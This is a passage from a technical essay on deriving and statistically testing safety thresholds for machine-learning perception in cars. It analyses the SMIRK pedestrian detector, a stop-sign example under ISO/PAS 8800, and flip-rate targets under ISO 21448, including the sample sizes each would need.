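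The tolerances appear only in the next step. Borg and colleagues adapted two of the six from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020) and based two more on earlier work by Henriksson's group. Another came from the safety-case method they were following, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). The table gives the results for the two networks together on data the developers had not used.

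| What the requirement covers | Pass mark | Origin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% of images | an example by Hawkins and colleagues | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% of images | earlier work by Henriksson's group | 3.2% |
| False alarms within 80 m | at most 0.1% of images | earlier work by Henriksson's group | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | Gauerhof and colleagues | 2.3% |
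| Position error within 80 m | at most 50 cm | Gauerhof and colleagues | 12.8 cm at worst |
| Speed | at least 10 images per second | judgement that more speed would barely shorten braking | 19 per second at worst |

AMLAS offers the 93% only to illustrate how to write a requirement, and gives no reason for the number. Borg and colleagues report that they validated it in a feasibility study and in simulated drives. But the detector they drove with found about 98% of visible pedestrians, so the drives don't show what would happen with one that only just reached 93%. (The published 94.4% is lower because its denominator includes images in which no pedestrian is visible.)

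The four-second warning has a firmer basis, because it comes from an earlier braking system and the team checked it against the car's braking distance at different speeds. The limit on misses is 70 times looser than the limit on false alarms. This fits the workshop's view that drivers can make up for a missed pedestrian but not for ghost braking, although the safety case includes no calculation that leads to a factor of 70.

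The team also used judgement to define what counts as a detection. After discussing sample images, they required the predicted box and the true box to overlap by at least half of their combined area. A badly drawn box around a real child therefore counts as a false alarm, although braking would be the right response.

### Misses in consecutive images

The camera delivers ten images per second, so one missed image delays braking by a tenth of a second. Ten misses in a row delay it by a full second, during which a car at 70 km/h travels 19 metres. A limit on the share of missed images doesn't distinguish such runs from scattered misses.

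The requirement on runs of five images addresses this, but the paper gives two versions of it. The text allows at most 1% of runs to have two or more misses, while the results tables allow 3%. With the anomaly detector switched on, 3,499 of 152,090 runs (2.3%) had two or more misses, so SMIRK meets the limit in the tables but not the one in the text.

If misses were independent, the overall miss rate of about 2% would produce two or more misses in only 0.4% of runs. The actual figure is six times as high, so the misses cluster. SMIRK's design could make this worse on the road, because SMIRK permanently ignores any object its anomaly detector has rejected. This rule prevents ghost braking, but one wrong rejection can make SMIRK ignore a real pedestrian until the collision.

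### Results by pedestrian and scene

Engineers from a separate company tested the networks on 208,884 images. These showed three human figures (a woman in business clothes, a male construction worker and a child) and two shapes, a cube and a pyramid. Each human figure appeared in the same 616 scenarios, crossing the road or moving along it at various speeds, angles and distances. The testers also split the results into slices.

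| Slice | Images | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer than 50 m | 92,028 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| 50 to 80 m | 65,330 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Running | 58,267 | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Walking | 149,617 | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Cut off by the edge of the image | 1,031 | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Male | 69,292 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Female | 69,291 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Child | 69,301 | 6.0% | 6.2% |

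Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all the requirements. Its results for the child look poor mainly because they include images taken from more than 80 metres away, where the requirements don't apply. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed the child in 0.8% of images.

The result for the smallest slice is harder to excuse. SMIRK missed 226 of the 1,031 pedestrians who were partly outside the image, or 22%, about three times the 7% limit. If the images were independent, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on this miss rate would be about 24%. Successive video frames are not independent, but even if correlation reduced the sample to the equivalent of 100 images, the *lower* bound would be around 15%, still above the limit. These pedestrians are also close to the car. The detector alone missed 165 of them, the same as its total number of misses within 50 metres.

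The paper describes the detector's weakness on partly visible pedestrians as expected, since partial views are a known problem for object detectors. But under the paper's own robustness requirements, the detector must perform as required in every situation within SMIRK's operating conditions. The practical effect could still be small if the pedestrian comes fully into view a tenth of a second later. To find out, a tester would have to count the encounters that led to late braking instead of the images in which the detector missed a pedestrian.

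The construction worker fails too, though the published slices don't show it directly. Adding the anomaly detector raised the number of images in which SMIRK missed him from 54 to 2,600. All the added misses, for every figure, were within 50 metres. If the worker appears in about as many of the close images as the woman does, SMIRK missed him in at least 8% of them, which is above the limit. The published 3.2% is an average over three figures, and the other two lower it.

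Without the anomaly detector, SMIRK would have failed the limit on false alarms, with a rate of 0.21% within 80 metres. That rate understates the problem because nearly all the images come from scenarios with a pedestrian. Subtracting the counts for the three human figures from the totals for all distances leaves 1,000 images from scenarios with shapes. The pedestrian detector alone raised 456 false alarms in these images, and the anomaly detector removed all of them. But the images come from only 40 scenarios, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of such scenarios with a false alarm is about 7%, even if the scenarios are independent.

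Too few of the simulated drives included the worker to settle the question about him. The team chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of settings appeared together at least once. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25, though it still hit the pedestrian in two of them, where the pedestrian had started only 15 or 20 metres away. The worker appeared in four. If SMIRK failed to brake for him 8% of the time, there would still be a 72% chance of seeing no failure in four drives.

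### Why slices are weaker than pairs

With the anomaly detector switched on, SMIRK missed the male figure 30 times as often as the female one. The slices compare one male construction worker with one woman in business clothes, so the difference could come from clothing, build or something else about the two figures rather than gender.

A counterfactual pair would differ only in gender. The simulator's catalogue has a man and a woman in each of three styles of clothing, so such pairs were possible. But the team put one member of each pair in the training data and the other in a test set, so none of the pairs could be used for a fair test.

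Slices can also differ in their mix of scenes. On its own, the detector missed walkers twice as often as runners, but 95% of its misses were beyond 80 metres, and almost all of those were images of the child. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence about walking and running at the distances where SMIRK has to work. Comparing images of the same figure at the same position, with only the speed changed, would remove this problem.

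Equal miss rates can hide differences between outputs, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. When misses are rare, though, the miss counts for each figure limit how often the outputs can disagree. On its own, the detector missed the worker 54 times and the woman 74 times, so it can have found one and missed the other in at most 128 matched pairs of images, or about 0.2%. This is good evidence about those two figures in those scenarios.

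A test with three pedestrian figures is not good evidence about men and women in general, because each figure counts as only one sample. Even if the figures were chosen at random and the detector passed with all three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of figures it would fail on would be 63%. Running more scenarios with the same three figures wouldn't lower that bound.

### A stop-sign detector with no stated confidence

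Britain's standards body, BSI, published another worked example three years later. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how to apply the car industry's new specification for AI safety to a network that detects stop signs. His example begins closer to harm than SMIRK does, with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles of driving. But the document never gives that number, so a reader can't check the requirements that follow from it:

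- the network must detect a stop sign, in the right place, in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it;
- where there is no stop sign, it must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame";
- it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement is ambiguous. It could mean that the network must be right on more than 99% of images without a sign, or that it may report false signs as long as its confidence is at most 99%. At SMIRK's rate of ten images per second, the first reading still allows one false stop sign every ten seconds on average, which other software would have to filter out.

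Hawkins explains that the 95% depends on the camera's frame rate, the braking distance and the number of detections the car needs before it acts, but doesn't show the calculation. The result depends heavily on how misses cluster. If each image has an independent 5% chance of a miss, the car will almost never miss a sign in ten consecutive images, but if the network misses the same few signs in every image, the car will miss one sign in 20.

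For testing, he replaces the three requirements with one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Average precision summarises how many detections are right, and how many signs the network finds, as the confidence threshold varies, and the mean is over the types of sign. To meet the robustness requirement, the network must keep this score across four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obstruction and three of damage to the sign.

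SMIRK's results show that a detector can have a high average precision and still miss many pedestrians. For pedestrians cut off by the edge of the image, the detector alone had an average precision of 0.93, which would pass a mark of 0.90. Yet at the threshold SMIRK uses, it missed 16% of them, over three times what the stop-sign requirement allows. Hawkins and colleagues warn in AMLAS that relying too much on a single measure can produce systems that meet the acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways.

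The six features have 1,728 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the network misses at most 5% of images, a tester needs 59 independent images with no misses. Doing this for every combination would take about 102,000 images of stop signs. The example's whole data set has about 52,000 images, which cover 43 types of sign and were taken in Germany, although the car will drive in Britain.

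The document's only robustness result is that the chosen network keeps its score above 0.90 until artificial haze reaches a strength of 0.5. The document gives no sample size or confidence interval, and it does not relate 0.5 to the "low", "medium" and "high" fog of the requirement. The aim was to show that the network copes with fog at least as well as a competent driver, but the example includes no measurements of drivers. Hu and colleagues' experiments with frosted and blurred photographs show how a tester could collect them.

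The haze test starts from counterfactual pairs, because each hazy image is an altered copy of a clear one. The average score doesn't show how often the network finds a sign in the clear image but misses it in the hazy one. A tester could measure that rate from the pairs and put an upper confidence bound on it.

### What the guidance asks for

AMLAS requires every safety case to include performance and robustness requirements, with at least one verification activity for each. The testers must be independent of the developers and must show that the tests cover the relevant kinds of variation and their combinations. They must also justify their claim that the test data are sufficient, but AMLAS lets them decide what counts as sufficient.

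AMLAS lets developers draw on the performance of an existing system, on safety standards, or on the views of experts and users to decide the level of acceptable risk, so its guidance allows them to borrow a threshold from similar work. But AMLAS expects the wider safety process to have already supplied an acceptable risk target. SMIRK's system requirement contains no such target, so its developers had nothing from which to derive the 7%.

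The specification behind the stop-sign example, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also avoids prescribing numbers. Its introduction says that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project has to build its own argument, and the specification includes sections on quantitative targets and threshold design to help. According to Hawkins, every test case needs a pass/fail criterion, and developers must report any part of the input range where the system doesn't meet its requirements. SMIRK's developers would therefore have to report that it doesn't meet its requirements for partly visible pedestrians.

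ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft international standard on statistical methods, is the document closest to invariance testing. A vote on the draft closed in April 2026, and ISO/IEC still lists it as under development. Its text (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input" and cites CheckList, Ribeiro and colleagues' toolkit, as an example of how to test it.

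The draft lists three kinds of test data. Testers can alter the inputs of an ordinary data set automatically during the test, collect "minimal pairs" (the draft's name for counterfactual pairs), or use two separate data sets, one normal and one abnormal, whose *main* difference is the feature under test. SMIRK's slices are closest to the separate data sets. With pairs or separate data sets, the normal inputs must represent the system's intended use. Testers must also try meaningful combinations of changes and evaluate each part of the input range against its own threshold.

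The draft requires developers to set and justify thresholds before the assessment, based on the task and its context. If they set none at the start of the project, they must choose one during development in light of the system's baseline performance. Like *DeepTest*'s tolerance for steering angles, this fallback could allow a poor baseline to justify a loose threshold.

The draft sets no numerical threshold, minimum sample size or confidence level, and mentions confidence intervals only in an example about retraining a network on resampled data. It counts a system as robust if "the measured failure rate is lower than that threshold". This rewards small tests. Against a 1% threshold, a system that fails on 2% of inputs will pass 67% of the time when tested on 20 inputs, but only 13% of the time when tested on 100. Comparing the upper confidence bound with the threshold would reverse the incentive,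 because a test of 20 inputs could then never pass a 1% threshold.

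## From a tolerable accident rate to a permitted flip rate

A tester can calculate a permitted flip rate from the rate of harm a regulator would accept, how often the system meets a relevant situation, and how often a flip in that situation hurts somebody. One of these inputs is usually a guess, and testing against the resulting rate can require far larger samples than any in the earlier cases.

### The acceptance criterion and the validation target

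ISO 21448, a standard for cars, covers hazards that arise even when no part is broken, such as when a sensor misreads a scene. Its acceptance criterion sets the level of risk that counts as reasonable. Its validation target is the value a test must reach to support the claim that the system meets that criterion.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason, so that the car behind may hit the braking car. The system must not cause rear-end collisions more often than human drivers do. The highest acceptable rate, A, is therefore the number of rear-end collisions in a year divided by the distance all cars drive in that year.

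To turn A into a test distance, the standard assumes that unintended braking follows a Poisson process, in which events are independent and occur at a constant average rate. At a rate of A, the chance of no events over a distance τ is e^(−Aτ). The tester needs this chance to be at most α, so

τ ≥ −ln(α) / A.

This is the zero-failure formula from the loan example, with distance in place of the number of applicants. The standard uses α for the confidence level, but here α is the error probability, so setting α = 0.95 in the formula above gives a distance 58 times too short.

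| Confidence | Distance without an event, as a multiple of 1/A | Chance that a system exactly at the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 67% | 1.1 | 33% |
| 95% | 3.0 | 5% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 1% |

Betschinske and colleagues write that the standard uses 67% confidence and that moving to 99% multiplies the test distance by 4.6. Starting from 67%, the factor is 4.2. A factor of 4.6 fits a starting level of 63%, where the test distance equals the average distance between collisions, so the 67% may be a slip. The standard doesn't require any particular level. At 63%, a system exactly at the limit would pass more than a third of the time.

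### From harm to flips

Treating every unintended braking as a collision is cautious, because often no car is close behind. ISO 21448 therefore allows developers to multiply the rate of hazardous behaviour by three probabilities: that the situation could cause harm, that nobody can control it, and that the result is severe. For an invariance test, they combine into a single chance that a flip leads to harm:

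harm per hour = relevant encounters per hour × flip rate × chance that a flip leads to harm.

A relevant encounter is one in which the attribute is present and the decision matters, such as a pedestrian crossing in the rain. Rearranging gives

permitted flip rate = hazard target / (relevant encounters per hour × chance that a flip leads to harm).

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that the hazard target is 1 in 10 million per hour, that the car has two relevant encounters per hour, and that 1 flip in 1,000 leads to harm. The permitted flip rate is then

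0.0000001 / (2 × 0.001) = 0.00005,

or one flip in 20,000 encounters. Supporting this limit with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 independent pairs with no flips. SMIRK's developers allowed misses in 7% of images, although a miss in one image matters much less than a wrong decision about a whole encounter.

Showing directly that the car meets the hazard target would take 30 million hours of driving without harm. The car would have 60,000 relevant encounters in 30,000 hours, a thousandth of that time. The reduction comes entirely from the assumption that only 1 flip in 1,000 causes harm.

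The calculation also assigns the whole hazard target to flips. A network that misses a pedestrian in both clear weather and rain produces no flip, but the pedestrian is still in danger. The developer has to reserve part of the target for such errors, which reduces the permitted flip rate.

### Sharing the target among 20 attributes

Suppose that 20 attributes share the target equally and that each has two relevant encounters per hour. The permitted flip rate for each attribute falls to 0.0000025. Demonstrating that rate takes about 1.2 million clean pairs per attribute, or 24 million in total. Relying on all 20 upper confidence bounds at once takes about 2.4 million per attribute.

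The smaller number is enough to support the overall target because the total can exceed the target only if at least one attribute exceeds its share. The smaller number was also enough in the medical tests where every attribute had to pass.

Equal shares can be wasteful when some attributes are rare. If snow affects one relevant encounter in 100 hours, its equal share of the target permits a flip rate of 0.0005, which can be demonstrated with only about 6,000 clean pairs. But that encounter rate is an average over all drivers, and people in snowy regions would meet these encounters much more often and bear more of the risk.

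A tester who cares only about the total can pool the attributes, as with the random pairs of attributes in the medical questions, if each attribute is as common in the sample as in traffic. The car has 40 relevant encounters per hour in this example, so the permitted average flip rate is again 0.0000025, and 1.2 million clean pairs are enough for all 20 attributes together. But a single attribute with a flip rate of 0.00005 could then use up the whole target.

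### How often a flip leads to harm

The chance that a flip leads to harm is the least certain input. If 1 flip in 100 leads to harm instead of 1 in 1,000, the permitted flip rate in the single-attribute example drops to 0.000005 and the required sample grows to 600,000 pairs.

In principle, the tester can also estimate the chance that a flip leads to harm from data. ISO 21448 lets developers estimate the factors in such a product separately and add up their error probabilities. With an error probability of 2.5% for each factor, the example requires about 74,000 pairs without a flip and about 3,700 flips that led to no harm. But a network that just meets the limit would need 74 million encounters to produce 3,700 flips, so the tester has to get the flips from a simulator or an older system. Betschinske and colleagues point out that data from an older system may not represent the new one.

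The chance of harm also depends on the situation. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model that plans a path and explains its decision in words. They applied eight changes, including noise, fog and darkening, to 1,996 recorded clips, giving 15,968 pairs of original and altered clips. The explanation changed in 34% of pairs. In those pairs the planned path moved 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres in the others. They sorted the pairs with changed explanations into six bands by how far the path moved, and called the top two high-severity.

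The table treats a changed explanation as a flip. The first and last columns follow from the published counts.

| Driving task | Flip rate | High-severity share of flips | High-severity share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 26% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 40% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Crossing an intersection | 36% | 8.8% | 3.1% |
| Obeying a stop signal | 25% | 11.8% | 2.9% |

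The flip rates for lane keeping and stop signals are almost equal, but flips at stop signals are four times as likely to be severe. If severity were proportional to harm, the same hazard target would permit a quarter as many flips per encounter at stop signals. Priyadershi and Frtunikj caution that they have no data on collisions, so their severity bands are only a proxy. In addition, 71% of the changes kept the same type of action, so a changed explanation isn't necessarily a new decision.

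They propose that a model should pass in each situation only if the noise stays below a tested level and the high-severity share stays below a limit. But they consider deriving that limit from a societal level of risk "out of scope". They set the noise level using a 15% tolerance on the model's average path error, which they call "reasonable but arbitrary".

That tolerance has the same drawback as *DeepTest*'s, because it grows with the model's error. The average error on clean images is 1.31 metres for lane keeping and 2.47 metres at stop signals, so the permitted increase from noise is 0.20 metres in the first case and 0.37 in the second. The study rates the model as safe under stronger noise at stop signals than in lane keeping, although its flips are more severe at stop signals. The stop-signal rating is also uncertain, because only 56% of resamples of the clips reproduced it.

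### Flips that cluster and sensors that fail together

The Poisson formula assumes independent events, but driving software makes many decisions about the same scene. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) warn that successive decisions are at best approximately independent.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this dependence with one probability that a run of the software fails and another that the next run fails when the last one did. If the second probability is 90%, a failure lasts ten runs on average. If the same number of failed runs were isolated, there would be ten times as many separate failures, but each would probably do less harm, just as scattered misses delay SMIRK's braking less than consecutive ones. The safest unit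 for the calculation is therefore the encounter, which counts as one flip if the car ends up acting differently.

Flips also cluster by place. In Priyadershi and Frtunikj's study, 26.5% of clips never flipped under any of the eight changes, and 2.5% flipped under all eight. If all clips were equally fragile and the changes acted independently, at most 3.6% would never flip and at most 0.02% would always flip. A driver whose commute includes a fragile scene would face the danger every day, even if the average flip rate met the limit.

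The direction of a flip matters as well, since failing to brake and braking without cause are not equally likely to cause harm. Salako and Muhammad found that records that count failures without distinguishing these two kinds can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

A second sensor can greatly reduce the failure rate if the two sensors rarely fail together. If a camera and a laser scanner each fail independently in 1 encounter in 1,000, both fail in 1 in a million. But heavy rain can impair both at once. If every failure came from rain that disabled both sensors, the pair would fail as often as either sensor alone.

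In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how much it matters to assume that versions of a program fail independently. They considered three versions that run once a second and vote on the output, each failing once in a million runs. The system fails about once in 100 million hours if the failures are independent, but without that assumption the hourly failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

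They also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable. A tester can avoid assuming independence by changing the inputs of all the sensors together and counting flips in the system's final decision. This does not reduce the number of pairs needed.

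### When a target met in one condition fails in another

The flip rate in the calculation is an average over encounters, so it can hide a high flip rate in one condition. If 5% of relevant encounters occur at night, a network that never flips by day could flip at night at 20 times the permitted average rate and still meet the limit. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) say that ISO 21448's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment. They tested whether a target met in one condition also holds in another.

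Patel and Jung's networks find cars in LiDAR scans, which measure distance with laser light. The system rejects detections whose uncertainty score is above a threshold. They chose thresholds to keep the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones within a target limit in one condition, then used the same thresholds in another. They compared near and far objects, clear weather and rain, and two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own detector.

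For each transfer, they compared a 95% interval for the share of wrong detections with the limit. The result was undetermined if the interval contained the limit. They tried limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and looser ones of 5% and 10% to see where the test could give a definite result.

With every scan counted as an independent sample, 168 of the 240 results were decided. But scans from one recording show the same cars and the same road, so they aren't independent. With whole recordings counted instead, only 5 results were decided, all of them passes at the 10% limit. With a threshold chosen in clear weather for the 10% limit, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17% in rain.

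A 1% limit takes at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and 368 to test it. The test needs more because its two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error at each end. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight. Patel and Jung conclude that the data can't show whether any of the three strict limits holds after a transfer. The results for individual scans are still a reason to suspect that some targets fail, but their stated error probability isn't valid.

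AUROC, a common summary score, would not have revealed the problem in rain. It measures how well the uncertainty score separates right from wrong detections, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. In rain, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, while the share of accepted detections that were wrong nearly doubled.

A system can also pass by accepting almost no detections, which keeps wrong detections rare but leaves cars undetected. Every transferred threshold that met the 1% limit in the scan-by-scan test rejected at least 71% of the correct detections, and some rejected nearly all of them. Patel and Jung therefore recommend adding a target for missed objects.

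Like SMIRK's slices, the rainy and clear recordings are not counterfactual pairs. They differ in place and traffic as well as weather, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of rain. Like Priyadershi and Frtunikj, Patel and Jung do not derive their limits from a tolerable level of harm. They leave that to the vehicle's safety argument.

### Ways to need fewer samples

Importance sampling makes rare events common during the test and corrects for this afterwards. The tester draws inputs from a distribution q in which flips are frequent, and weights each flip by how likely its input is in use:

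estimated flip rate = (1/n) × Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the samples that flip.

Here p is the operational distribution. The tester has to know both p and q, and q has to cover every kind of input that can cause a flip. If q leaves out one kind, the estimate is too low, and the tester cannot tell this from the data.

Soil engineers use the same method to estimate how often slopes collapse. In *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026), 300 simulated slopes gave a failure probability of 0.00091, with an interval from 0.00065 to 0.0012. If that is a 95% interval, ordinary random sampling would need about 46,000 slopes to match its precision. But the choice of method for calculating a slope's stability mattered much more than the sampling error. A different method gave a probability of 0.00011, about an eighth as high, also with a fairly narrow interval.

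The same risk applies to simulated rain. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had used importance sampling to shorten road tests, partly because a route has too many features to describe with a known distribution. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses a different weakness by proposing an estimator whose error guarantee holds for a finite number of samples.

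Multilevel splitting divides one rare event into a chain of more common ones. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applies it to neural networks, using a score s(x) that reaches 0 when the network violates the requirement:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ Lₖ₋₁).

The tester draws random inputs and estimates how many reach the first level, L₁. The tester then uses those that do as starting points to find more inputs above L₁, estimates how many of these reach L₂, and repeats the process for each later level. For a braking network, s could measure how close the changed image comes to reversing the decision.

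Six steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each multiply to a probability of 1 in a million. With 1,000 independent samples per step, or 6,000 in total, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate. Random sampling would need about 19 million samples to be as precise. The real saving is smaller, because the samples within each step are correlated and finding them takes extra runs.

The method needs a known distribution of changes and a score that rises gradually towards a violation, so it doesn't work on a system that reveals only its final decision. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that researchers have used the method to estimate how often driving software with many parameters fails.

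In Bayesian methods, the tester describes earlier evidence as a prior distribution over possible flip rates and updates it with the test results. Even a prior meant to be neutral can affect the result. A flat prior requires the same distance without an event as the formula in ISO 21448. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near zero, which reduces the required distance by 36% at 95% confidence without any new evidence. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until the field agrees on how to include earlier knowledge.

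Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less than a full prior. In a simple version, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the flip rate is at or below some goal ε, which is stricter than the limit p. The method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits this statement. After n clean pairs, the confidence that the flip rate is at most p is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

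With a limit of 0.00005 and a goal ten times stricter, an assessor who uses no prior needs 60,000 clean pairs to reach 95% confidence that the network meets the limit. An assessor who is already 90% confident that it meets the goal needs about 17,000, while one who is 50% confident needs about 65,000. One who is already 95% confident needs no test, because a network that meets the goal also meets the limit.

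The saving is therefore only as trustworthy as the earlier evidence. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and Flynn argue that prior knowledge helps if the vehicle's design justifies strong expectations of safety before it goes on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds that the method makes testing feasible only for certain combinations of required reliability and prior belief. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) stresses that the test must use the final software. Retraining the network therefore means collecting new evidence.

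Formal proof can replace sampling within a small region. For a given image, a program may be able to prove that the decision stays the same for every change of up to, say, two brightness levels in each pixel. Like the exact calculation for tree models in the loan example, such a proof covers more variants than anyone could test. But the developer has to describe the region mathematically, which is much harder for rain than for brightness. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system for it.

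Proofs about single images don't reduce the number of encounters the tester needs either. If a proof succeeds for each of 60,000 randomly drawn encounters, the tester can state with 95% confidence that it would fail for at most 0.005% of encounters in use. A test of ordinary pairs needs just as many encounters for the same bound, but each proof covers every change in the region instead of one.

### Whether testing can show very low rates at all

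Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish the reliability that aircraft need. They considered a failure probability of 1 in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. At that rate, observing a single failure would take over a million years with one system, or 114 years with 10,000.

Finding and fixing faults did not solve the problem. The researchers fitted a trend to data from a program whose failure rate had fallen with each repair. According to the trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

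Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They saw no way to validate a failure rate of a billionth per hour in systems that rely on complex software. They did not consider such targets absurd, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

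Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing would last 16 days instead of a million years. They set this case aside because flight controls process at least ten inputs per second.

An invariance test on whole encounters is closer to the exception. If each version of an encounter took a tenth of a second to process, one computer could test 60,000 pairs in a little over three hours and the 24 million pairs for 20 attributes in 56 days. The illustrative hazard target is also 1,000 times looser than the aircraft target. Computing time is therefore a smaller obstacle than finding enough independent encounters.

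In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied that their earlier work had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They wrote that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that confidence then depends on whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers can be trusted.

Littlewood and Strigini also describe two opposite responses to this problem. Some engineers reject probabilities for design faults because they consider such figures unobtainable and likely to encourage self-deception. Others argue that because proof is impossible, it is reasonable to certify software by how it was developed. Littlewood and Strigini reply that following good practice doesn't guarantee a very low failure rate, and that comparing the two approaches itself requires an estimate of how often certified systems fail.

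*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

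The program that judges the answers in an invariance test is simple, because it only compares two outputs. The program that edits the inputs is a bigger concern. Suppose 1 rain edit in 10,000 hides the pedestrian completely, which changes the right answer. A perfect network would then produce about six flips in 60,000 pairs and fail the test. The tester can find this error by looking at the six images.

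The opposite error cannot be detected from the results, however many simulated pairs are tested. Suppose that 1 real encounter in 1,000 involves heavier rain than the editing program can produce, and that the network flips on a tenth of those. These encounters alone contribute 0.0001 to the overall flip rate, which is twice the permitted rate.
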